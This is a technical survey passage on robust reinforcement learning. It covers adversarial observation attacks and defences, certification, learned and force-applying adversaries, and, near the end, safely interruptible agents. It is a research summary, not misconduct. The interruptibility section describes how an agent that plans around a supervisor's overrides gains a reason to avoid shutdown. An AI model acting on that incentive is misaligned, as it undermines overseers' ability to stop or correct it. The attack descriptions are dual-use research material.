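*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) builds the perturbation set into a formal model, the state-adversarial MDP. When the true state is s, an adversary picks an observation ŝ from the perturbation set B(s), and the agent chooses its action from π(a | ŝ). The reward and the next state depend on that action and on the true s. In a robust MDP, by contrast, the agent observes the true state and the adversary changes the transition probabilities.

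The adversary knows the agent's policy and always gives the same false observation in the same state. For a fixed policy, the worst-case value satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

A program can start with any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, a property called contraction, so the values converge to the exact worst case. With γ = 0.99, about 230 rounds reduce the error tenfold. The method works because the adversary faces an ordinary MDP of its own, in which its actions are the false observations and its reward is the negative of the agent's.

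Finding the best policy is much harder. In an ordinary MDP, the agent can choose the best action for each state separately. Here, one observation may stand for several true states, so an action that helps in one may do harm in another.

### Three states and no best policy

A small example in the appendix of the 2020 paper shows how much this matters. It has three states in a ring and two actions, "stay" and "move on". The agent earns 1 for moving on from state 1 or staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may report any state as any other.

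Without an adversary, the best policy moves on from state 1 and stays in the other two. It earns 1 on every step, for a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The adversary can reduce this value to zero. In state 1 it reports state 2, so the agent stays and earns nothing. In states 2 and 3 it reports state 1, so the agent moves on and earns nothing.

The same happens to every deterministic policy that stays after one observation and moves on after another, because the adversary can then make the agent take either action wherever it chooses. The only other deterministic policies are "always stay" and "always move on". An agent that decides by tossing a fair coin on every step ignores its observations, so the adversary cannot influence it.

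| Policy under attack | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy of the ordinary MDP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

Every deterministic policy does worse than the fair coin from at least one state. In an ordinary MDP, by contrast, for any random policy there is a deterministic one that does at least as well from every state. The last row shows the same calculation for a biased coin, which does better than the fair coin from every state.

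The example also proves that sometimes no memoryless policy is best in every state. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, since "always stay" does. That requires staying after every observation, because the adversary would otherwise report whichever state makes the agent move on. But an agent that always stays earns nothing from state 1, where flipping a coin earns 50. The designer therefore has to decide which starting states matter most.

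The negative result applies to agents that act on the latest observation alone. In this example the outcome of each move is certain, so an agent that knows its first state and remembers its own actions can work out where it is without observing, and it earns the full 100.

Zhang and colleagues also give a limit on the damage. It uses the total variation distance between two action distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any group of actions. If D is the largest such distance between the policy's response to a true state and its response to any observation in that state's set, then the loss from the worst attack is at most

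2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest absolute reward) × D.

For the coin, D is zero, and so is the loss. In other cases, the limit is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the factor in front of D is 19,802, although no policy in the example can lose more than 100. The theorem guarantees a loss below 1 only if the action probabilities change by no more than about 0.00005. This does not give a useful guarantee for a real agent, but it suggests training a policy whose action probabilities change little when the observation changes a little.

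### Penalising changes of action

The first defence adds D, or something easier to compute, to the training objective. Consider PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. For a robot, its neural network outputs an average motor command μ(s), and the agent adds random variation with standard deviation σ. The penalty for one state and one motor is

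max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))² / 2σ².

If the worst false reading shifts the command by 0.3 and σ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.18, so the total variation distance is at most 0.3.

In each round of training, the agent acts and records the states it visits. For each state, the program searches the perturbation set for the observation that changes the command most. It then adds the penalty, multiplied by a weight κ, to the usual objective and updates the network. At the true state, the change in the command and its slope are both zero, so a search that starts there and follows the slope never moves. Zhang and colleagues therefore either add random noise to the search or compute an upper bound on how much the network's output can change over the whole set. Lowering this bound also limits the true maximum.

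A deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network, needs a different penalty because it takes the action with the highest value. If a* is the best action for the true observation, the penalty is the largest amount by which any other action's value exceeds that of a* at any observation in the set. Training reduces the penalty until the value of a* is higher than every other action's by a small margin c throughout the set, after which the penalty has no further effect.

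In the 2020 tests on simulated walking robots, ordinary PPO scored 5,271 on the Humanoid task without an attack and 884 under the strongest of five attacks. With the penalty, it scored 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest one. The gain was smaller on the one-legged Hopper, where the attacked score rose from 734 to 1,403. Training on attacked observations without a penalty was worse than no defence, and on Humanoid such an agent scored only 234 even without an attack.

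In the video games, the attacker could change each pixel by 1/255. An ordinary DQN won every game of Pong by 21 points without an attack and lost every game by 21 points with one. The penalised agent won by 21 points in both cases. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the ordinary agent's score fell from 34 to 0 under attack, while the penalised agent scored 30 with or without the attack.

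The choice of attack made a large difference to these results, and testing with random noise alone would have made the undefended Hopper agent look almost safe. The agent still scored 2,915 with random noise in its readings, but it scored 1,505 when the attacker chose the readings that changed its actions most, and 779 under an attack called robust Sarsa. In robust Sarsa, the attacker learns the Q-values of the agent's fixed policy by a rule like SARSA's, then looks for the reading that leads the agent to the worst action in the true state.

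The smoothness penalty does little harm where similar observations call for similar actions, as they usually do when a robot balances, but it does more harm where the right action changes abruptly. In the cliff grid, the agent should go right in the column before the goal and down in the next column. A policy that responds the same way to neighbouring readings cannot do both.

### Training against a learned adversary

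The penalty treats every change of action as equally bad, whether or not it reduces the agent's return. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, instead trained an adversary to lower the return directly. When the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary's problem is an ordinary MDP, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can train it. The adversary sees the true state, outputs a change to the agent's readings, and receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed. A program trims the change to keep it within the perturbation set. Training the adversary requires running the agent many times, but it doesn't require access to the agent's network.

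This produced much stronger attacks. On Ant, a four-legged robot, robust Sarsa had reduced an ordinary agent's score from 5,687 to 268, meaning the robot more or less stopped. The learned adversary reduced it to −872 by making the robot walk backwards. It also lowered the scores of agents trained with the smoothness penalty more than robust Sarsa had. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, one such agent scored 3,808 under robust Sarsa and 2,908 under the learned attack.

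If the adversary is fixed, its false observations follow a fixed rule, so the agent faces a POMDP. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this on a grid with traps, where an adversary could report any neighbouring cell as the agent's position. An agent following the policy that is optimal under correct observations repeatedly walked into a trap. A POMDP solver found a policy with eight memory states that removed almost all of the attack's effect. The grid example used no neural network, so the fault lay in the policy itself, and a more reliable image recogniser would not have helped.

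Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) trains the agent and the adversary in turns. It holds the adversary fixed while the agent learns to act on false observations, then holds the agent fixed while the adversary improves, and repeats. The agent can use a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information from earlier steps. For each method, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents, attacked each in six ways and reported the one with the median robustness. The table gives their 2021 scores without an attack and under the strongest attack.

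| Task | Ordinary PPO | Smoothness penalty | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

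Neither defence is better on every robot. ATLA without the penalty did badly on Ant, which has 111 sensor readings for an attacker to alter, while the penalty alone halved HalfCheetah's score when there was no attack. Combining them gave the best score under attack on all four tasks. Memory alone did almost nothing, since an LSTM agent trained without an adversary scored −513 on Ant under attack. A heavier penalty was no substitute for ATLA either, since the largest weight tried on Hopper reduced the score without an attack to 1,436.

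The adversary is itself a neural network, so it may fail to find the worst attack, and the agent learns to resist only the attacks it encounters in training. Training two networks in alternation also takes a lot of computation, so the method has mostly been limited to tasks with a modest number of sensor readings.

### Keeping track of where the agent could be

An agent with memory can also reason explicitly about which states its observations leave open. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, give the agent a set of possible true states, M, without probabilities. It starts with every state that could have produced the first observation. After each action, the agent works out every state it could have reached from M, then discards those that could not have produced the new observation. It chooses the maximin action, the one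 whose lowest Q-value over M is highest:

a = argmax_a min over s in M of Q(s, a).

The faulty column sensor shows why the agent needs both parts. If the sensor reads "above the goal", the agent may be there or one column short. Going down is worth −1 in the first case and −113 in the second. Going right is worth −2 in both, because a wall stops the agent if it is already in the last column. The maximin action is therefore "right".

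After that move the agent is certainly above the goal. An agent that remembers the set of cells it might be in knows this, since both possibilities lead to the same cell, and it goes down whatever the next reading is. A pessimistic agent without that memory sees "above the goal" again, considers the same two cells, and presses against the wall forever, even when every reading is true.

The experiments show the same pattern. In a continuous grid world with gold to find and a bomb to avoid, the agent that used only the maximin rule averaged −71 under a strong attack, the agent that used only a belief averaged 46, and the full method averaged 176. Under the same attack, an ordinary DQN averaged −53 and an agent with the smoothness penalty averaged −100. Without an attack, the full method averaged 163, about the same as the ordinary DQN's 157. Each average is over ten episodes, and some scores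 varied widely. Under another attack, for example, the full method averaged 114 with a standard deviation of 114.

Training also anticipates the attacker. The update has the form of Q-learning, but its target is

r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action the agent would take after the attacker had chosen the most damaging reading in s′. Sun and Zheng bound the resulting loss, and the bound grows with 2ε. The true state may lie ε to one side of the reading while the state the agent fears lies ε to the other. Like the 2020 bound it has (1 − γ)² in the denominator, so it is far too loose to certify an agent in practice.

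Exact sets can't be computed for large problems, so the grid-world agent uses a recurrent network that outputs several guesses about the true state. For video games, the method, called DP-DQN, instead uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. From the frame the agent receives, the model produces a set of plausible clean frames. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 15/255, penalised agents lost Pong by 20 or 21 points, while DP-DQN won by about 19, close to its score of 19.9 without an attack. On Freeway, DP-DQN scored about 29 with and without the attack, slightly less than the 30 the penalised agent scored without one. The slower of DP-DQN's two diffusion models makes the agent slow to act.

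DP-DQN works because pixel noise rarely produces an image the game could show, so the model only has to find the nearest image that makes sense. This depends on the attacker's false frames being implausible, and later attackers managed to make plausible ones.

### What a certificate covers

An agent's score under a tested attack may overestimate its worst-case score, because a stronger attack may exist. A certificate is a proof that no attack within the perturbation set can push the score below a stated value. For a problem small enough to fit in a table, the contraction described earlier provides a certificate. For neural networks, the upper bounds in the smoothness penalty can prove that no permitted observation changes the agent's current action.

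Zhang and colleagues certified every action of their 2020 Pong agent against perturbations of up to 1/255, which also guaranteed its score. They certified 98.4% of actions in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner, although the attacks they tried did not lower the score in either game. Certifying most actions does not guarantee a score, because a single changed action can lead the agent into situations that nobody has checked.

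Randomised smoothing gives a weaker certificate for larger changes. The program adds random noise of standard deviation σ to the observation many times and takes the action that comes up most often. If that action has probability p, no change smaller than

σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of its squares over all inputs. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.92, the certified radius is 0.14.

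In May 2026, *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) tested such methods on a team of four agents that must cross an 8×8 grid to separate goals within 64 steps. Each agent sees a 5×5 window around itself, in three layers of zeros and ones that mark obstacles, other agents and the direction of its goal. All four use the same network, so a reading that misleads one agent can mislead the others. One agent's wrong turn can also block a neighbour. Success is the share of agents that reach their goals. The study ran 30 episodes in each of 21 attack settings, which ranged from random sensor noise to attacks computed from the network's gradients.

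| Training | No attack | Average over attacks | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% |
| Attacked observations and smoothness penalties | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% |
| The same, with a smoothing term added during training | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% |
| The same, with smoothing learned from recordings afterwards | 57.5% | 61.4% | 0.8% |

Training on attacked observations had failed in the 2020 robot tests. Ahmed combined this training with the penalties, attacked only 30% of the examples, and computed those attacks against a frozen copy of the ordinary agent. When attacks were computed against the agent as it learned, it soon stopped exploring. He also kept the version of the network that did best under attack, rather than the one that did best on clean observations.

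The policy in the last row had the largest certified radius in the study but performed worst when deployed. Its network learned from another agent's recorded journeys, and it reached states that the recordings did not cover when it made its own choices. The certificate also applied to a version of the policy that adds noise before every decision, and that version succeeded only about 65% of the time without any attack. The best policy had an average radius of 0.141. An attack that changes all 75 inputs by 0.2 has a size of 0.2 × √75 = 1.73 on the same scale, so the certificates are far too small to cover the attacks in the table.

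The worst-case figures should also be read with some caution. The 2.5% success rate comes from a single-step attack of size 0.2. When Ahmed used ten smaller steps from five starting points, with the same limit, ordinary PPO still succeeded 72.5% of the time. The attacks are designed to change individual actions rather than to make the team fail, so a more thorough search can do less damage. Ahmed does not claim to have found the true worst case. The 77.5% is an average over three repetitions of the final stage, which ranged from 72.5% to 84.2%. Rounding the observations would be a simpler remedy for part of the problem. True observations contain only zeros and ones, so rounding would undo any change below 0.5. Ahmed excludes such processing to compare training methods, but a designer could use it.

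### False images that look right

Sun, Liu and colleagues (November 2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the best defences had looked strong because the attacks were weak. Those attacks change every pixel slightly but leave the content of the image intact, so a pedestrian stays where it was. Their own attack, SHIFT, changes the content, for example by removing the pedestrian from the image.

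SHIFT trains a diffusion model on ordinary play to generate the next frame from the last four frames and actions. During an attack, it steers the model towards frames that lead the agent to choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state. A second network, trained to reproduce normal frames, steers the result towards frames the game could show. The attacker knows the agent's policy and defences and sees every true state.

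One version, SHIFT-O, starts from the true history and alters a detail, such as the pedestrian. The other, SHIFT-I, continues from the false frames it has already shown, so the agent follows an imaginary journey. For example, a driving agent may see that it has passed the crosswalk when it is still approaching it. The table shows average scores over ten runs with every frame under attack, with SHIFT-O listed first. DMBP is another defence that uses a diffusion model and the recent history to recover the true frame.

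| Task | Ordinary DQN, no attack | Smoothness penalty | DP-DQN | DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 / −20.8 | −20.6 / −21.0 | −14.0 / −20.6 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 19.4 / 19.4 | 21.8 / 10.6 | 22.0 / 19.2 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −375 / −337 | −116 / −303 | −185 / −302 |
| AirSim driving | 40.3 | 5.4 / 3.7 | 18.8 / 4.8 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

The Freeway scores are worse than they look because, as Sun and Zheng had noticed, an agent that ignores the screen and always moves forward scores about 21. The best defended agents did no better than that under SHIFT-O and did worse under SHIFT-I.

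When SHIFT-O attacks only a quarter of the frames, the results are more mixed than the paper's claim to break all known defences suggests. DMBP scored 31.0 on Freeway and 65.4 on Doom, not far below an ordinary agent under no attack. In Pong, both diffusion defences still lost by 9 or 10 points. SHIFT-I did about as much damage at a quarter as at full frequency in most cases, but the lower figure understates how often it deceives the agent. It keeps showing the agent an imagined trajectory between the steered frames, so the agent never sees a true observation.

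These results undermine the assumption that observations close in pixels are also close in meaning. On a standard similarity measure where identical images score 1, SHIFT-O's Freeway frames scored 0.999 against the true ones, while frames with noise of up to 15/255 per pixel scored between 0.59 and 0.75. A missing car changes few pixels but probably changes them by much more than 15/255, which would put it outside the set of errors the agents trained against. The proof for Pong at 1/255 and the penalty's results against small errors still hold, but neither applies to this attacker. The main comparison does not include ATLA, which Sun and colleagues consider too computationally demanding for images, or the 2024 agent that tracks its possible states over time.

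Enlarging the perturbation set would be a difficult fix, because a maximin car that allowed for pedestrians missing from the image would have to brake at every crosswalk, even the empty ones. Earlier frames help the agent rule out some possibilities, since pedestrians do not vanish from one frame to the next. Sun and colleagues accept that an agent that knows its surroundings well may detect SHIFT-O this way. SHIFT-I avoids sudden changes but drifts away from the truth, so a single true observation can expose it if it arrives before any harm occurs. A second sensor that the attacker cannot reach could provide that observation.

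## Training an agent whose actions may be overridden

An agent with perfect sensors can still go over the cliff if something else chooses some of its moves. Ordinary Q-learning does not account for this, because it computes its target as if the agent were certain to be in control in the next state.

### A target that includes the worst action

Klima and colleagues assume instead that an adversary takes over in the next state with probability κ (kappa) and picks the action that is worst for the agent. The next state s′ is then worth

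V(s′) = (1 − κ) max_a Q(s′, a) + κ min_a Q(s′, a).

They call this the κ-operator, and Q-learning with this value in its target Q(κ). When κ is 0, it is ordinary Q-learning.

Suppose κ is 0.1 and a move takes the agent to the edge of a slightly longer cliff, 12 moves from the goal. The best action there is worth −12 and stepping down is worth −113, so the cell is worth 0.9 × (−12) + 0.1 × (−113) = −22.1. In a safer cell 16 moves from the goal, the worst action only wastes two moves, so the cell is worth 0.9 × (−16) + 0.1 × (−18) = −16.2. The edge cell is therefore worth about 6 less than the safer cell under Q(κ), whereas it is worth 4 more under Q-learning. The move onto the edge has a reward of −1, which makes its target −23.1. If the agent had stored −13 for that move and its learning rate is 0.1, the update lowers the stored value to about −14. Later updates lower it further, because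 κ also reduces the values of the cells that follow.

The agent can learn this without experiencing a takeover, because it only needs to know what the bad action leads to, and it finds that out by exploring. The adversary's choice is the action with the lowest Q-value in the agent's table, so the adversary doesn't need a separate table. In the general form of the method, the designer lists several possible controllers, such as an attacker or a motor that moves at random, and gives each a probability that may depend on the state. If the designer knows that a gust affects only one particular cell, the agent therefore doesn't have to be careful everywhere.

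The same change works for Expected SARSA, a version of SARSA that averages the values of the actions the agent might take next instead of using the value of the one it took. With 10% exploration, this average is about −14.6 in the edge cell. Expected SARSA(κ) weights the average by 0.9 and the value of the worst action by 0.1, which gives about −24.5.

### Why the values settle

If two tables of Q-values differ by at most 3 in every entry, their highest values in any state differ by at most 3, and so do their lowest values and any weighted average of the highest and lowest. Mathematicians call an operation with this property a non-expansion. With a discount factor below 1, the update is then a contraction, like the one for false observations, so all starting tables lead to the same final values.

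Klima and colleagues use this to prove that Q(κ) and Expected SARSA(κ) converge for any fixed κ, under the usual conditions on learning rates and rewards. For Expected SARSA(κ), the proof also requires a fixed exploration rate, and they leave open whether the method converges if exploration fades out while κ stays fixed. If κ falls to zero, Q(κ) converges to the ordinary Q-values. But the contraction needs a discount factor below 1, and none of their experiments use discounting, so this argument does not cover them directly.

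### Two agents in control of one robot

The method extends to two agents that share a reward and choose their actions together. With probability κ one of them loses control, and each is equally likely to be the one:

V(s) = (1 − κ) max_a₁ max_a₂ Q(s, a₁, a₂) + (κ/2) min_a₁ max_a₂ Q(s, a₁, a₂) + (κ/2) min_a₂ max_a₁ Q(s, a₁, a₂).

This value also converges, because nesting one non-expansion inside another gives a non-expansion.

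The order of the minimum and maximum matters. Suppose one agent moves a robot vertically, the other moves it horizontally, and a puddle lies diagonally below and to the right of the robot.

| | Second agent stays | Second agent moves right |
|---|---|---|
| First agent stays | −11 | −10 |
| First agent moves down | −12 | −110 |

With κ at 0.1, the formula gives a value of −10.15. The paper describes an attacker who moves last, but under the formula as written, the healthy partner can respond to the attack. If the attacker makes the first agent move down, the second agent can stay put, so the robot misses the puddle. If the partner doesn't notice the attack and moves right as usual, the robot enters the puddle and the value falls to −15.05. Two-agent Expected SARSA(κ) covers this second case, because the healthy partner keeps to its policy while the attacker picks the worst action against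 it.

### Results on the cliff and among the puddles

Klima and colleagues tested the two-agent version in a puddle world, where a robot travels from the top left to the bottom right of a grid. One agent can move it up, down or not at all. The other can move it left, one or two cells right, or not at all. The rewards are the same as in the cliff grid, with puddles in place of the cliff. The agents exchange information freely while they learn.

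In the main test, each method trained for 100,000 episodes without attacks, then ran for 50,000 test episodes in which an adversary took over at each step with a fixed probability between 0.001 and 0.2. The κ methods were given this probability in advance and trained with κ set to match. In the puddle world they clearly beat the ordinary methods, and Q(κ) performed best across the whole range. Even at 0.001, it found a path as short as Q-learning's but farther from the puddles.

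On the cliff grid the advantage was smaller, and at some attack rates the κ methods did about as well as Expected SARSA or SARSA. Klima and colleagues attribute this to the grid having few paths that are both short and safe. Exploration probably contributes too, since SARSA and Expected SARSA take a detour even without κ to allow for their own random moves.

The κ methods' advantage over Expected SARSA also shrank with long training when attacks occurred during training. Over the first 100 episodes, the κ methods earned more than all the other methods, especially under attack. Over 100,000 episodes, they still beat Q-learning and SARSA, but Klima and colleagues claim only that the κ methods did at least as well as Expected SARSA.

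A designer will rarely know the attack rate exactly, so a further test kept κ at 0.1 while the true rate varied around it. The κ methods still beat every ordinary method in the puddle world and performed about as well as SARSA on the cliff, where SARSA's results varied widely between runs. The true rates were all fairly high, so this test doesn't show how much an agent loses when takeovers are a hundred times rarer than it assumes.

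### Taking over or pulling on the controls

An override may replace the agent's action only partly. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) compares two models. In the probabilistic model, an adversary takes over with probability α, as in Q(κ). In the noisy model, the robot always carries out the blend (1 − α)a + αb, where a is the agent's action and b is the adversary's. A takeover resembles a sudden push, while a blend resembles a constant force, such as extra weight on the robot.

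The two models call for different policies. Suppose a car must avoid an obstacle straight ahead. It can steer anywhere from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right), and its reward is its distance from the centre. Let α be 0.1. In the probabilistic model, a car that always steers to 1 earns 1 when it is in control and 0 when the adversary steers it into the obstacle, for an average of 0.9. Steering at random would not help, because only one of them, the car or the adversary, sets the position at any moment, so neither gains by guessing what the other will do.

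In the noisy model, the adversary can pull a car that always steers right back to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the car instead chooses far left or far right with equal probability, and the adversary has to act before seeing the choice, any pull helps in one case as much as it hurts in the other, so the average is 0.9. Tessler and colleagues prove that the probabilistic model always has a deterministic optimal policy, and that in the noisy model the best policy may have to be random.

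They also show that the probabilistic model is a robust MDP with a rectangular set of models. The designer only has to choose α, rather than list every transition function that seems possible. But the set covers only errors that some available action could have caused. If none of the agent's actions can burst a tyre, this kind of training doesn't prepare it for a burst tyre.

In experiments on simulated robots, Tessler and colleagues trained one neural network to choose the agent's actions and another to choose the adversary's. They tuned the settings on Hopper, using body masses the agent had not seen in training. The probabilistic version did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15, while the noisy version showed no clear pattern. Both networks were deterministic, so the noisy version could not have learned a random policy even where one was needed. On most of the other robots, both versions did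 better than ordinary training, even when nothing disturbed the robot.

The exception was the balancing pole, where the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the settings tuned on Hopper did not suit the task, or that the adversary was strong enough to stop the agent from learning to balance at all.

They also tried training without letting the adversary act, so that it affected only the values the agent learned, as in Q(κ). This preserved most of the benefit of the noisy model but not of the probabilistic one. There is therefore good evidence that agents on small grids can prepare for takeovers they have never experienced, but less evidence that agents using neural networks can. One likely reason is that an exploring agent on a small grid eventually visits every cell, while a robot that nobody pushes rarely visits the states that follow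 a push, so its network has little data for estimating their values.

### How much experience the agent needs

Neither of these papers gives the number of episodes the agent needs. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu et al., 2023) does so for the probabilistic model. Its algorithm keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every Q-value. The agent takes the action with the highest optimistic estimate, but with the chosen override probability a simulated adversary substitutes the action with the lowest pessimistic estimate. The two estimates move closer together as data accumulates. The gap between them at the start state bounds how far the current policy can be from the best one, and the algorithm outputs this bound with each policy as a certificate.

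With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the number of episodes needed to come within ε of the best robust policy grows as

SAH³ / ε²

when ε is small, apart from logarithmic factors. This matches the known lower limit for an ordinary MDP, so preparing for takeovers does not make learning harder in this sense. A general algorithm for two-player games would need more episodes, by a factor of A or H². Liu and colleagues also give a version that doesn't estimate the transition probabilities, but its bound is larger by a factor of H².

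These worst-case bounds are a poor guide to actual training times. For 48 cells, four actions and episodes of 100 steps, the expression above gives 192 million episodes for an error of 1 when total reward ranges from 0 to 100. In tests on the cliff grid and a balancing pole, agents trained for an override probability of 0.2 earned much more under disturbance than agents trained without overrides. They also learned faster than agents using the method of Klima and colleagues. Unlike Q(κ), this algorithm acts out the takeovers during training, so it needs a simulator or another setting where a fall does no harm.

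### An opponent that pushes the body

So far, the adversary has only used actions also available to the agent. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* lists other powers researchers have given it, including applying forces to the simulated body. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) introduced this method, known as RARL, in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. The adversary can push Hopper's foot, for example, or both feet and the torso of the two-legged HalfCheetah. As in the later ATLA, the adversary receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed, and the two train in turns.

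This training is meant to prepare the agent for errors in the simulator. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the difference acts like an extra force on the feet, so an agent that can cope with many such forces should also cope with a floor that nobody modelled. The opponent's strength determines how cautious the agent becomes. Pinto and colleagues compare this strength to the fraction of worst outcomes used in CVaR, with a stronger opponent corresponding to a smaller fraction.

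"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) trained 50 policies per task with its own method and 50 with ordinary training, starting from different random settings. After changes to the robots' mass or friction, the RARL policies generally kept more of their reward than the ordinary ones. RARL also had a higher average reward on the four harder tasks when nothing disturbed the robot. The gap was smaller between the best single policies. RARL's best scored 5,444 against 5,093 on HalfCheetah and 5,854 against 5,418 on Walker2d, but it was slightly behind on Hopper (3,590 against 3,614) and Swimmer (354 against 358). Part of the benefit therefore seems to be that fewer training runs failed.

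Pinto and colleagues warned that a very strong opponent makes learning unstable and can stop the agent from ever completing its task. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) cites a later finding that RARL can be unstable even in linear-quadratic problems, which are among the simplest in control theory. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) notes that RARL and related methods assume someone has already tuned the opponent's powers to a realistic level. Without that tuning, the opponent may choose conditions that never occur, and the agent gives up reward to prepare for them.

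Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, examined what happens during such training. On a running task, the opponent kept knocking the robot into states where it was low, tilted and hardly moving, so it saw little of the good running it was supposed to learn. Their remedy changes the opponent's reward to

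−(r + R(s)),

where r is the agent's reward and R(s) measures how far the robot is past certain danger signs, such as a minimum height for its torso. Suppose a push lowers r from 0.2 to 0.1 but raises R from 0 to 0.5. An ordinary opponent gains 0.1 from this push, while the new one loses 0.4, so it learns to ease off when the robot is about to fall. In a comparison with five random seeds, easing off in risky states gave higher and steadier returns than ignoring the risk, and pushing harder in those states made training much worse.

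Wu and colleagues also found an unintended form of caution in their learning algorithm. It trains two networks to estimate each Q-value and uses the lower estimate to avoid overconfidence. Under attack, the two estimates diverge, so the lower one becomes too pessimistic. The researchers therefore penalize disagreement between the networks.

They report better performance and robustness than earlier methods on a range of simulated robots. But the designer has to list the danger signs, whereas RARL was meant to avoid the need to list what could go wrong. An agent trained against an opponent that eases off may also be less prepared for a push when it is already off balance. Nine years after RARL, researchers still train agents against learned opponents, but they no longer assume that the most damaging opponent is the best one for training.

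### When the override is legitimate

All these methods treat an override as damage, which is wrong when the override comes from a person supervising the agent. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. Trying to carry in a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, so a robot that takes the interruptions into account stays indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor job more important. More generally, an agent that accounts for a supervisor's overrides when it plans has a reason to avoid them.

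Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns the policy that would be best without further interruptions. They prove that Q-learning has this property in finite problems where every state remains reachable. An interruption changes the action the robot carries out, but the Q-learning target uses the best action in the next state regardless. SARSA lacks this property because its target uses the action the robot carried out, even if the supervisor imposed it.

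The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action, so interruptions cannot always succeed during learning. In one schedule that meets this condition, a press of the stop button fails with probability c/ln(t) at step t, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, about 14% of presses would fail at step 1,000 and 7% at step one million. A smaller c makes failures rarer but slows exploration in the states where people interrupt the agent.

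*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to any rule that changes the agent's actions, including rules that depend on its policy. It shows that whether a method is on-policy or off-policy does not determine whether it responds to such changes. Other researchers had suggested that on-policy methods respond and off-policy methods ignore the changes, but a version of SARSA that draws the next action from the agent's own policy, instead of using the imposed one, ignores them too. Evolution strategies, which make small random changes to a policy and keep those that raise its total reward, respond the most.

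| Learning rule | What it learns from | Response to overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best action in the next state | Ignores them |
| SARSA, next action drawn from the agent's own policy | Action the agent would have taken | Ignores them |
| Ordinary SARSA | Action carried out | Allows for overrides in later states |
| Evolution strategies | Total reward | Also allows for any effect of the policy on the overrides |

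For the first two rules, the agent has to record the action that was carried out, not the one it chose. If a supervisor turns the robot left but the robot records "right", even Q-learning treats the left turn as a possible result of "right", just as it learns about pushes on the cliff grid.

Because it ignores overrides, the warehouse robot keeps going out and earns 0.5 per attempt when it could earn 0.6 indoors. Langlois and Everitt add that such an agent will not learn to avoid damaging its own motors, because it values each action as if it could always carry that action out.

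Q(κ) responds to the κ that the designer sets, not to the overrides that occur. If κ is the same in every state, the agent can only reduce the harm from an override, but if κ varies, the agent also has a reason to prefer states where the assumed risk of an override is lower. A designer who expects both faults and supervision can therefore set κ to cover only the faults and, when the supervisor intervenes, record the supervisor's action as the one carried out. The system must then distinguish faults from interventions, which may be difficult if an intruder can send the same commands as the supervisor.

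## Playing against an opponent known only in part

An agent that prepares for the worst possible opponent is safe, but most opponents are weaker, and the agent gives up much of what it could earn from their mistakes. This tradeoff is clearest in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game, the average result when both sides play equilibrium strategies. A best response to a model of the opponent earns the most if the model is accurate, but it can lose heavily if the model is wrong.

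A strategy's gain and exploitability show where it stands between these extremes. Gain is how much more than the value of the game the strategy earns against the modelled opponent. Exploitability is how far below that value its earnings can fall against an opponent who knows the strategy.

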